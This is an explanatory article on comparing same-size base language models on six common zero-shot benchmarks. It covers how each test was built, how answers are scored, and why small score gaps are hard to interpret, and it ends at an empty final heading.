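# Comparing language models of equal size on zero-shot benchmark suites, and what small score gaps mean

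## Why models of equal size are compared on a shared set of tests

Researchers who propose a new design for a language model usually support it with a table comparing their model with existing models of about the same size. The table lists each model's scores on a handful of short English tests, along with their average. Six tests recur in these tables: LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. The tests require a model to finish a passage, pick a sensible continuation or answer a school science question. If a new 1.4-billion-parameter model averages one point more than another of that size, readers will want to know whether the new model is better, and whether its design is the reason.

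Gaps that small are common. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new way for a model to update its memory and tried it on nine tests, including these six. In one of two configurations, at about 1.55 billion parameters, the new model averaged 50.53% and GDN-2, the design it modifies, averaged 49.91%. The abstract presents this 0.62-point difference as a main result, although it comes from one training run of each design.

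### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. In training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. A model's size is its number of parameters. A base model has had only this training and has not yet been taught to follow instructions.

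The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This product is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, called the log-likelihood. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025) defines perplexity equivalently as the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of the true next tokens. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

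Testing software can also use log-likelihood to test a base model. It adds each possible answer to the question and selects the one to which the model gives the highest probability, usually with some adjustment for length. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls such a test zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples and nobody adjusts the parameters for the task, so the model's correct answers come from its general training.

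### Holding size fixed

Size alone has a large effect on scores. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the design behind most current language models, at sizes from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. With plentiful data, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the parameter count, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. When the amount of training text is the limiting factor, the loss follows a similar power law with an exponent of −0.095, so doubling the text multiplies the loss by about 0.94. The network's shape mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, a smaller difference than halving the size would have made.

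Accuracy on the six tests also rises with model size. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens, and published zero-shot scores for all eight. The table shows the scores for six of these models, with the unweighted mean of each model's six scores added.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
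| 125 million | 42.7 | 33.7 | 64.6 | 43.6 | 26.6 | 52.0 | 43.9 |
| 350 million | 54.3 | 43.6 | 70.2 | 46.5 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 54.7 | 75.1 | 53.8 | 35.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 62.8 | 75.6 | 58.2 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 43.7 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 70.2 | 71.1 |

Between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters the mean rises by 3.8 points. On that slope, one point is worth roughly a fifth more parameters. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 1.4-billion one by a point, then, the extra parameters explain the lead and the design need not come into it. (Brown and colleagues scored the ARC tests a little differently from later practice, so the figures are good for the slope and less good for comparison with newer tables.)

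Training text can matter even more than size. *HobbyLM* (2026) compared small released models using the same software and found that their ranking followed training tokens more closely than parameters. Every model that beat the paper's own 500-million-parameter model had trained on at least 7.5 times as much text. But token count is a crude measure of training text. *Arkios* (2026) cites published ARC-Easy scores of 57% for Pythia-1.4B, which trained on 300 billion tokens, and of 55% and 57% for two models of about a billion parameters that trained on 3 trillion. The two models trained on ten times as much text scored no higher than Pythia on that test, and four or five points higher on ARC-Challenge.

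### Why perplexity does not settle the matter

Models are trained only to predict text better, but perplexity cannot replace tests when two models use different tokenizers, because it is calculated from the average loss per token. Suppose two models give the same article the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,500. If one tokenizer splits the article into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the losses per token are 2.5 and 2.0 and the perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, even though both models predict the article equally well.

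The usual fix is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) preferred this measure, bits per byte, for that reason in *The Pile*. It equals the loss per token times the number of tokens per byte, divided by ln 2. The two models in the example have the same bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) that this fix is incomplete. They considered untrained models that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, so the loss per token is log V. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and reduces the number of tokens in a text, but the two effects do not cancel. Untrained models with different vocabulary sizes therefore get different scores, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best.

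They also examined 85 versions of one network, all trained on the same documents but each with a different tokenizer. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the task score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. A reliable predictor would have a correlation close to −1. Noise must explain some of this weakness, since the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they do from run to run. However, the least noisy of the four benchmarks had the weakest correlation.

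The choice of validation text, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss, also matters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives a case in which changing this text reverses which of two training collections looks better. Even on a well-chosen text, loss and accuracy measure different things. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if the right option gets a higher score than the wrong ones, even if all of them are improbable. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models whose test accuracy kept improving while their validation loss got worse, the usual sign of overfitting. The gap in log-likelihood between right and wrong options was still widening.

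Some abilities barely affect a model's loss. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, found that a change that helped small models recall stored items did not lower the loss of language models with about 500 million parameters. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found no useful correlation between training loss and the ability to handle long texts. Both results are reasons to test abilities directly, but they are weaker reasons to use these six tests, none of which involves a long document.

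The conflict between perplexity and test average in the *KDA+* table comes from a single test. Among five models that rely entirely on a fixed-size memory, KDA had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text, 7.70 against 7.80 to 7.89 for the rest. Yet it averaged 49.02% on the nine tests, more than a point behind the two leaders. It trails only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions outside the usual six tests, on which it scored 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Without BoolQ, KDA has the best average of the five.

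There is still a good case for perplexity. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots mean accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag, against bits per byte on validation text, and runs of different sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build their method on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across architectures and tokenizers, if they are trained on the same data. The near-zero correlations among the 85 tokenizers appear to conflict with these results, perhaps largely because those models are all about equally good. A relationship that is clear across a wide range of losses can disappear within a narrow one.

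Loss also distinguishes small models more finely than benchmark scores do. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses loss as its primary measure at 150 million parameters. At that size, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponds to only one or two points of mean accuracy, and scores on individual tests are too noisy to rank methods finely. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* used only perplexity because early models trained on 4 billion tokens showed no sign of learning on any benchmark.

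A team choosing among its own runs that use the same text and tokenizer is probably right to trust the loss first. Models from different teams seldom share either, and a common set of tests has an advantage over perplexity for comparing them because the questions and right answers are the same for every model.

### From GPT-3 to Pythia

Before GPT-3, researchers normally tested a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of each task. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts that GPT-2 had already shown that one model could attempt many tasks without this further training. Brown and colleagues then tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning on dozens of datasets, at every size in their series. Later developers copied the sizes. GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT both have models at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which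 is why so many tables still have rows near those figures.

GPT-3 was a poor baseline for researchers outside OpenAI, which sold access to the model without releasing its parameters or training text. Gao and colleagues had to pay for each query and could afford to run it on only a tenth of most of their test sets. Their research group, EleutherAI, went on to supply the shared materials. Its training collection, the Pile, holds 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, books, computer code, court opinions, Wikipedia and the Enron emails. Most large models of the time were trained mainly or wholly on Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, and the group expected a more varied mixture to give models broader knowledge.

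EleutherAI also wrote the lm-evaluation-harness, the software that most of these papers use to run the tests. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why it was needed. LAMBADA, ARC and HellaSwag were not designed for models of this kind, so they had no official procedure for testing a base model, and each laboratory devised its own. Changing only the prompt style could shift a score by more than 20 points and reorder the models. The harness gives each test a default procedure that everyone can run.

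The third piece was a set of models to compare against. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile in the same order. They stopped training at about 300 billion tokens to match GPT-3 and OPT, and ran the evaluation harness themselves instead of copying other people's scores. Their models performed about as well as OPT models of equal size.

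Comparing models of equal size requires deciding which parameters to count. Each model stores tables, called embeddings, that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, and in a small model these tables make up much of the parameter count. Pythia-160M has only 85 million parameters outside them, whereas Pythia-1.4B has 1.2 billion. Lourie and colleagues found that the counting method makes little difference to a fitted scaling law. It can still make a large difference when comparing two small models with different vocabularies.

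Gu and Dao (2023) introduced Mamba, a model that keeps a fixed-size memory in place of the Transformer's attention, which looks back over all the earlier text. They reported that their 3-billion-parameter version averaged 4 points more than the Pythia model of that size and also beat the 7-billion-parameter one, and concluded that it matched Transformers twice its size. Having Pythia models of several sizes let them relate the score gap to a difference in size, and so make a claim about the design. In GPT-3's own series, doubling the model's size raised scores by close to 4 points.

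### The suite in 2026

Three years later, researchers still follow this custom, mostly for models that a university group or a small company can afford to train. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) uses the same six tests and reports their plain mean. *Neural Spectral Capacity with Residual Context for Heterogeneous Resource Allocation within Transformers* (2026) adds two more for models with 374 million parameters, and *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) adds one for models with about 4 and 8 billion. In *Voltic*, Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026) argue for a new memory mechanism partly from an eight-test average at 45 million parameters. *CART* (2026) and *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) each use a different four of the six. Pythia-1.4B still serves as a reference point, for example in *Arkios*.

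One reason the same tests persist is that harder ones cannot separate one design from another at this scale. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, small and medium-sized models score close to zero or to guessing on mathematics problems, trivia and programming. Another reason is habit. Zhang and colleagues took their nine tests from the paper that introduced GDN-2, and anyone who wants to be comparable with *KDA+* will have a reason to use the same nine. Even so, the lists have come to differ between papers. Averages over six, seven and nine tests are different quantities, so a reader needs to check which tests each paper included before comparing their figures.

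## What the six tests ask and how they were made

The six tests come from five papers published between 2016 and 2019, before GPT-3 made zero-shot testing common. All five teams worried that machines could pick up answers from surface clues, so they used the software of their day to make their tests harder, and their choices still affect what a score means. LAMBADA's team dropped passages that simple word-predicting models found easy. ARC's team kept all its questions but used a search program and a program that measures word associations to separate the hard ones from the easy ones. The other three teams filtered questions or wrong answers with BERT or RoBERTa, Transformers that Google and Facebook released in 2018 and 2019.

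### LAMBADA: the last word of a passage

LAMBADA is the only one of the six tests that is not multiple choice. The model reads a passage from a novel with the last word missing and must supply that word. In one passage, the narrator settles under a shady tree with toast, fruit and cold, clean water, and says in the final sentence that this nearly made up for the lack of something. The missing word is "coffee", which a reader could not guess from the final sentence alone.

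Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, looked for such passages in a collection of unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would not help. They ran four simple language models over the passages and dropped any in which one of the models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Crowd workers then filtered the rest. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word, and if the guess was right, a second person did the same. If both were right, up to ten more people saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each, and the passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one in 25 passages got through the human stages, which left 10,022. The test set that researchers use today contains 5,153 of these.

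The passages kept in LAMBADA are an unusual sample of English. In more than 80% of them, the missing word appears earlier in the passage, compared with fewer than 15% of the passages the crowd workers started with. Proper nouns, mostly characters' names, make up 48% of the answers. Much of the test is therefore working out which earlier name or object the last sentence refers to. This makes LAMBADA the most relevant of the six tests to the designs discussed above that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, although passages of about 75 tokens don't test that memory's capacity much.

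Chance level is effectively zero, since the answer could be any word. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage gets 7.3%. None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested got above 0.1%, though one of them guessed 21.9% of last words correctly in unfiltered passages from the same novels. They acknowledged that the filter made such low scores almost inevitable. They gave no overall human accuracy. Two people in a row guessed the last word of every passage, but a third would sometimes miss it, especially since a sensible synonym counts as wrong.

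LAMBADA circulates in two versions. The original release is in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, a common format for language data at the time. OpenAI restored ordinary formatting before testing GPT-2, and EleutherAI distributes that version as *lambada openai*. Base models usually score several points higher on OpenAI's version, as expected given that they trained on ordinary text. Capital letters also help them identify names. The evaluation harness offers both versions, as "lambada_standard" and "lambada_openai". Scores on the two are not comparable, and a column headed just "LAMBADA" could hold either.

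OpenAI's own LAMBADA scores for GPT-2 need extra care. According to LLM Reference, a catalogue of published scores, the GPT-2 paper describes a filter for stop words (very common words such as "the", which seldom end a sentence) that raised the largest model's accuracy to 63.24%. The paper does not make clear whether the 762-million-parameter model's score of 60.12% also depends on the filter. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, david5819, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran the smallest GPT-2 through the harness on OpenAI's copy of the text and could not match the published results. The harness applies no stop-word filter, which may be the reason.

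### ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge: school science

In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, most of them American, for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Nearly all the questions have four options and a few have three or five, so random guessing scores 25.02% on average.

A question belongs to ARC-Challenge if two simple programs both get it wrong. If either gets it right, it goes into ARC-Easy. The first program joins the question to each option in turn, searches a web collection of 50 billion tokens for a sentence that resembles the result, and picks the option with the best match. The second picks the option whose words are most strongly associated with the words of the question. It measures association by pointwise mutual information,

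PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ],

where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated.

Both programs correctly answer an ARC-Easy question about barometers and air pressure, because many web pages state that a barometer measures air pressure and the two terms often appear together. Both fail on an ARC-Challenge question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

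The names of the two sets can mislead, because the rule for sorting questions doesn't consider how hard they are for pupils. Questions for eighth-grade pupils make up 41% of each set, and the other grades also have similar shares in both. ARC-Challenge is better described as a set of questions for which looking up a sentence or following word associations leads to the wrong answer. The two programs score 1% and 2% on it, and only because they get partial credit for ties.

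As a result, small language models, which probably rely heavily on word association, can do worse than guessing. In *pythia-70m-sft-hh*, on Hugging Face, usvsnsp posted harness results for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that had received further training. It scored 17.6% on ARC-Challenge, or 21.8% with an adjustment for answer length. A small model whose score rises from 18% to 25% has improved, even though the higher score is no better than guessing.

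On ARC-Easy the same two programs score 74% and 78%. These scores are inflated because the programs were used to define the set, but it is still striking that the 2.8-billion-parameter models in the table at the end of this section score 64% and 70%.

Researchers use the test split of both sets, which has 2,376 questions in ARC-Easy and 1,172 in ARC-Challenge. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses the same 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, but in a format for chat models. Clark and colleagues did not report a human score for either set.

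It is hard to tell how much the questions test reasoning and how much they test knowledge. Clark and colleagues sorted 100 Challenge questions by type and found that some require a definition or a basic fact, while others require combining several facts, making a comparison or doing a calculation. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, objected that these categories had no clear definitions, wrote their own and had ten annotators apply them. They also found that a large collection of science sentences often contained enough information to answer a Challenge question, even when a simple search of it returned nothing relevant. Clark and colleagues estimated that the collection contains knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. The web text used to train a base model very likely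 contains the facts too, so the model's score depends on how many of them it has retained and whether it can combine them.

### HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

Each HellaSwag item gives the beginning of a description and four possible continuations, one of which is real. In one item, a woman is outside chasing a dog she wants to bathe. In the right continuation, she gets the dog wet before it runs off again. In another item, about driving, a wrong option is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

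HellaSwag replaced an earlier test called SWAG, in which a language model wrote the wrong endings. When SWAG appeared in 2018, the best systems scored under 60% and people scored 88%, but BERT passed 86% within a few months. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on the endings without the beginning of each description, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, where guessing would give 25%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of machine-written text.

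SWAG's makers had tried to prevent this with a procedure called adversarial filtering, which selects wrong answers by their power to fool a classifier. Zellers and colleagues kept the procedure but used much stronger models in it. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate endings for each real beginning. For HellaSwag this was the original GPT, released by OpenAI in 2018.
2. The researchers split the items at random into two groups.
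3. They train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones. Here the classifier was BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters.
4. They run the classifier on the second group. Wherever it easily spots a generated ending, they swap in another that is more likely to fool it.
5. They split the items again and repeat with a fresh copy of the classifier, until its accuracy stops falling.
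6. People check the results, and the researchers replace generated endings that are in fact reasonable.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the generator. With endings from SWAG's old generator, the procedure could not lower BERT-Large's accuracy below about 75%, because every candidate was recognizably machine-written. With endings from GPT, it fell below 30%.

The beginnings came from captions of videos in the ActivityNet collection and from WikiHow how-to articles. After filtering, people could pick the real ending for 93.5% of the WikiHow items but only 60% of the video items. The filter selects endings that a classifier labels as real, and some of those also make sense to people. Several rounds of checking raised human accuracy on the video items to 94%, but also made the questions easier for BERT. Longer endings give both people and the classifier more chances to notice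 a mistake, so the team compromised on two sentences for WikiHow.

On the finished test, people scored 95.6%, while BERT-Large scored 47.3% after training on tens of thousands of HellaSwag questions. The paper's "zero-shot" column covers topics missing from the training questions, but the models in it had still trained on the task. The answers to the official test split are not public, so researchers use the validation split. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) count 10,042 questions in it, about two thirds from WikiHow, and report faults in many of them.

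HellaSwag's difficulty thus depends on GPT, which generated the wrong endings, and BERT, which selected among them. A later language model that predicts text much better than GPT did will often give GPT's endings a low probability, whether or not it understands the events described. In Gu and Dao's tables, the Mamba model with 790 million parameters scores 55.1% without training on any HellaSwag questions, well above BERT-Large. Some of that progress must be real understanding of how events unfold, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

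### WinoGrande: who or what the blank refers to

WinoGrande is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. By 2019, models were scoring about 90% on versions of the challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting regularities in the wording.

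Paid crowd workers wrote the WinoGrande questions as pairs of sentences that differ in a key word, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics more varied. In a typical pair, the first sentence says that Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time to get ready for school. The second sentence replaces "less" with "more". Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50% on average. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

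A lighter form of adversarial filtering called AfLite, which deletes questions but writes no new answers, then removed most of what was left. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the trained network to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random questions, to predict the right option from these numbers, and tested each classifier on the questions it had not seen. A question's score was the share of those predictions that were correct. They then deleted the highest-scoring questions, up to 500 per round and only those scoring at least 0.75, and stopped when a round had fewer than 500 to delete.

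The method detects patterns that a person would hardly notice. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores some blocks. One sentence explains that it finds one of the two exciting, and the twin sentence says dull instead. A classifier can solve both by matching "exciting" to the toy the monkey loves and "dull" to the one it ignores. The pair looks fine by itself, but writers had used the same structure many times.

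AfLite left 12,282 questions. Researchers report scores on the 1,267 in the validation split because, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains, the answers to the test split are not public. People scored 94.1% on the validation split. RoBERTa scored 79.3% after training on all 40,938 training questions, including those AfLite had deleted. When it trained only on the 9,248 that AfLite kept, it did no better than chance. Base models without such training improve slowly on this test. *WinoWhat* cites 66.6% for Pythia-12B and 69.2% for Meta's LLaMA 2 at 7 billion parameters.

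Filtering also removed one twin from many of the pairs. A model that ignores the key word gets exactly one question right in each complete pair, which holds it to 50%, but it can score higher on questions whose twin is missing. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions have no twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and adds that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the original definition of a Winograd schema.

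### PIQA: everyday physical knowledge

Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of achieving it. For example, to find a small object lost on a carpet, should you cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or a hair net? The hair net works because it lets air through and stops the object, but people rarely write such things down. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) built PIQA to find out whether a model could learn them from text alone.

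To write PIQA's questions, crowd workers took inspiration from pages on instructables.com, a site where people explain how to make things. Each worker wrote a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. Without the site as a prompt, workers kept thinking of the same kitchen and garage tools. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Other workers then answered the questions, and the team dropped those on which these workers disagreed, including some that needed specialist knowledge such as woodworking terms.

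Bisk and colleagues also filtered PIQA with AfLite, using BERT-Large where WinoGrande used RoBERTa. A filter built around one model makes a test especially hard for that model. After training on PIQA's questions, BERT-Large scored 66.8%, below the much smaller GPT at 69.2%, although BERT generally beat GPT on other tests. RoBERTa was less affected and scored 77.1%. The low scores in the original paper therefore partly reflect the choice of filter.

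Researchers use the 1,838 questions of the validation split. Chance level is 50%, and people scored 94.9%. As with HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the human score comes from a majority vote among several people, taken after researchers had removed questions on which people disagreed. All three human scores are therefore probably higher than a single person would get on a fresh set of such questions.

### What each test draws on, and where scores start

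The table's second column lists the abilities each test plausibly draws on. These overlap, since HellaSwag's how-to articles also need physical knowledge and many LAMBADA passages depend on knowing who is speaking. The last two columns give zero-shot accuracies from Gu and Dao, with the Pythia model first and the Mamba model second. In the smaller pair, Pythia has 160 million parameters and Mamba has 130 million. Both of the larger models have 2.8 billion.

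| Test | Plausibly draws on | Questions | Chance | People | About 150 million | About 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Broad context | 5,153 | near 0 | not reported | 33.0 / 44.3 | 64.7 / 69.2 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuation | 10,042 | 25 | 95.7 | 30.2 / 35.3 | 59.3 / 66.1 |
| PIQA | Physical knowledge | 1,838 | 50 | 94.9 | 61.4 / 64.5 | 74.0 / 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 25 | not reported | 43.2 / 48.0 | 64.1 / 69.7 |
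| ARC-Challenge | School science, where word association misleads | 1,172 | 25 | not reported | 24.1 / 24.3 | 32.9 / 36.3 |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun reference | 1,267 | 50 | 94.1 | 51.9 / 51.9 | 59.7 / 63.5 |

Models with about 150 million parameters score at or near chance on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, so these tests give almost no evidence of which model is better. On HellaSwag they score only 5 to 10 points above chance. LAMBADA has no options to guess from, so its scores have the most room to vary, and they do vary the most. Mamba-130M leads Pythia-160M by 24.5 points summed over the six tests, with 11.3 of those points coming from LAMBADA, 0.2 from ARC-Challenge and none from WinoGrande.

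At 2.8 billion parameters, scores on all six tests are clearly above chance. Pythia is 34 points above chance on HellaSwag, 10 on WinoGrande and 8 on ARC-Challenge.

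## How answers are scored and averaged

A base model only assigns probabilities to text, so the testing software needs a rule for turning those probabilities into answers. Researchers use several such rules, and two tables with the same column headings may contain scores calculated with different ones.

### From probabilities to an answer

For an ARC question, the evaluation harness builds a prompt from the word "Question:", the question itself and, on a new line, the word "Answer:". The prompt leaves out the list of options. The software then does the following:

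1. It joins the first option to the end of the prompt.
2. It runs the model once over the joined text. The model predicts the next token at every position, so one run gives the probability of each token in the option, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens.
3. It adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, ignoring the tokens of the prompt.
4. It repeats this for the other options and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

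Biderman and colleagues wrote these steps out in full because most papers leave them out. For an option *a* made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, following a prompt *x*, the total is

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

HellaSwag, with four endings for each of 10,042 items, takes about 40,000 of these calculations.

Researchers call this the cloze format. The alternative is to print the options in the prompt with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Small base models mostly cannot handle this lettered format. GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters, which is close to guessing. In *OLMES*, Yuling Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard for such decisions and tested both formats on 15 base models. One 7-billion-parameter model began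 to handle lettered questions only after about 400 billion tokens of training, more than Pythia or Mamba was trained on.

Strong models show the opposite pattern. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% with letters. Tables of small models therefore normally use the cloze format. A large laboratory's ARC-Challenge score probably comes from lettered questions, so the two figures are not comparable.

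### Correcting for length

Scoring by total log-likelihood favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one. Suppose option A has a log-likelihood of −6.0 and is 12 bytes long, while option B has −9.0 and is 24 bytes long. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) On the total, A wins, since it is e³, or about 20, times as probable as B. Per byte, A scores −0.5 and B scores −0.375, so B wins. The same predictions can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on the scoring rule.

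EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives four rules:

- Raw: log P(a | x). The harness reports the resulting accuracy as "acc".
- Per token: log P(a | x) divided by the number of tokens in the option.
- Per byte: log P(a | x) divided by the number of bytes in the option. The harness reports this as "acc_norm", and it is what papers on small models usually mean by normalised accuracy.
- Unconditional: log P(a | x) − log P(a | u), where *u* is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question before it. This measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

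The harness does not report per-token scores, because they depend on the tokenizer. In the example above, suppose that A is three tokens long and scores −2.0 per token. If the tokenizer splits B into six tokens, B scores −1.5 and is chosen, but if it splits B into four, B scores −2.25 and A is chosen. Two models could therefore agree on the probability of every text and still get different test scores. This dependence on the tokenizer seems relevant when comparing models, although Gu and colleagues consider it irrelevant because the rule only ranks options within one model. In their ARC-Easy results, OLMo-1B leads TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses a different tokenizer, by 1.4 points with per-token scoring and trails it by 1.2 with per-byte scoring.

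The unconditional rule corrects for uncommon wording. Some right answers are phrases that people seldom write, such as "whirlpool bath" where "bathtub" would be more usual, and a model gives them a low probability whatever the question. The rule offsets this by subtracting the log-probability the model gives the option without the question. This also removes useful information when the wrong answers are improbable in themselves.

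No rule is best for every test. The table shows the accuracy Gu and colleagues measured for Pythia-1B under each rule. Their prompts included five worked examples, so the figures are not zero-shot.

| Test | Raw | Per token | Per byte | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.9 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| HellaSwag | 39.2 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
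| PIQA | 70.3 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 60.1 |

The correction matters most on HellaSwag, where the endings are long and vary in length. Dividing by length raises Pythia-1B's score there by almost 9 points, and the average score of the 15 models by 17. On PIQA it lowers Pythia-1B's score by 1.4 points, though it raises the scores of most of the larger models.

Length correction can also introduce a bias. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, Pythia-1B scores 56.6% with raw scoring and 61.1% with per-byte scoring. "Yes" has one more letter than "no", so dividing by length shrinks its negative score more, and the model picks "yes" more often. Gu and colleagues call this gain accidental and recommend raw scoring for BoolQ.

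### The special rules for LAMBADA and WinoGrande

The harness counts a LAMBADA answer as correct if greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, would produce the missing word. If the word consists of tokens y₁ to yₘ, each yᵢ must be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, given the passage and the tokens before it.

This rule, too, depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model gives the name "Tom" a probability of 35%, "Marianne" 30% and "Martin" 20%, and the right answer is "Marianne". If the tokenizer stores each name as a single token, the model picks "Tom" and is wrong. If the tokenizer instead splits "Marianne" and "Martin" after "Mar", that first piece has a probability of 50%, so the model picks it over "Tom". It then picks "ianne" over "tin" and gets the right answer. Names make up nearly half of LAMBADA's answers and tokenizers often split them, so part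 of a LAMBADA gap between models with different tokenizers could come from this. It cannot affect Mamba's lead over Pythia, because those models share a tokenizer.

In WinoGrande, the options fill a blank in the middle of a sentence. In one item from *winogrande raw*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the item ends "The ___ is small." The harness fills the blank with "garage" and then "backyard", calculates the probability of "is small." given the text before it in each case, and picks the option that makes this ending more probable. It does not compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences.

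According to the harness's notes on the test by Sakaguchi and colleagues, this method, called partial scoring, comes from Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018). Trinh and Le found that most of their language models' mistakes when scoring whole sentences came from the probability of the substituted word itself, which favored common words. On the 273 original Winograd sentences, partial scoring corrected about 63% of one model's mistakes, and it beat whole-sentence scoring for all ten models they tried. Length correction makes no difference to partial scoring, since the scored text is the same for both options.

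### One test, several published scores

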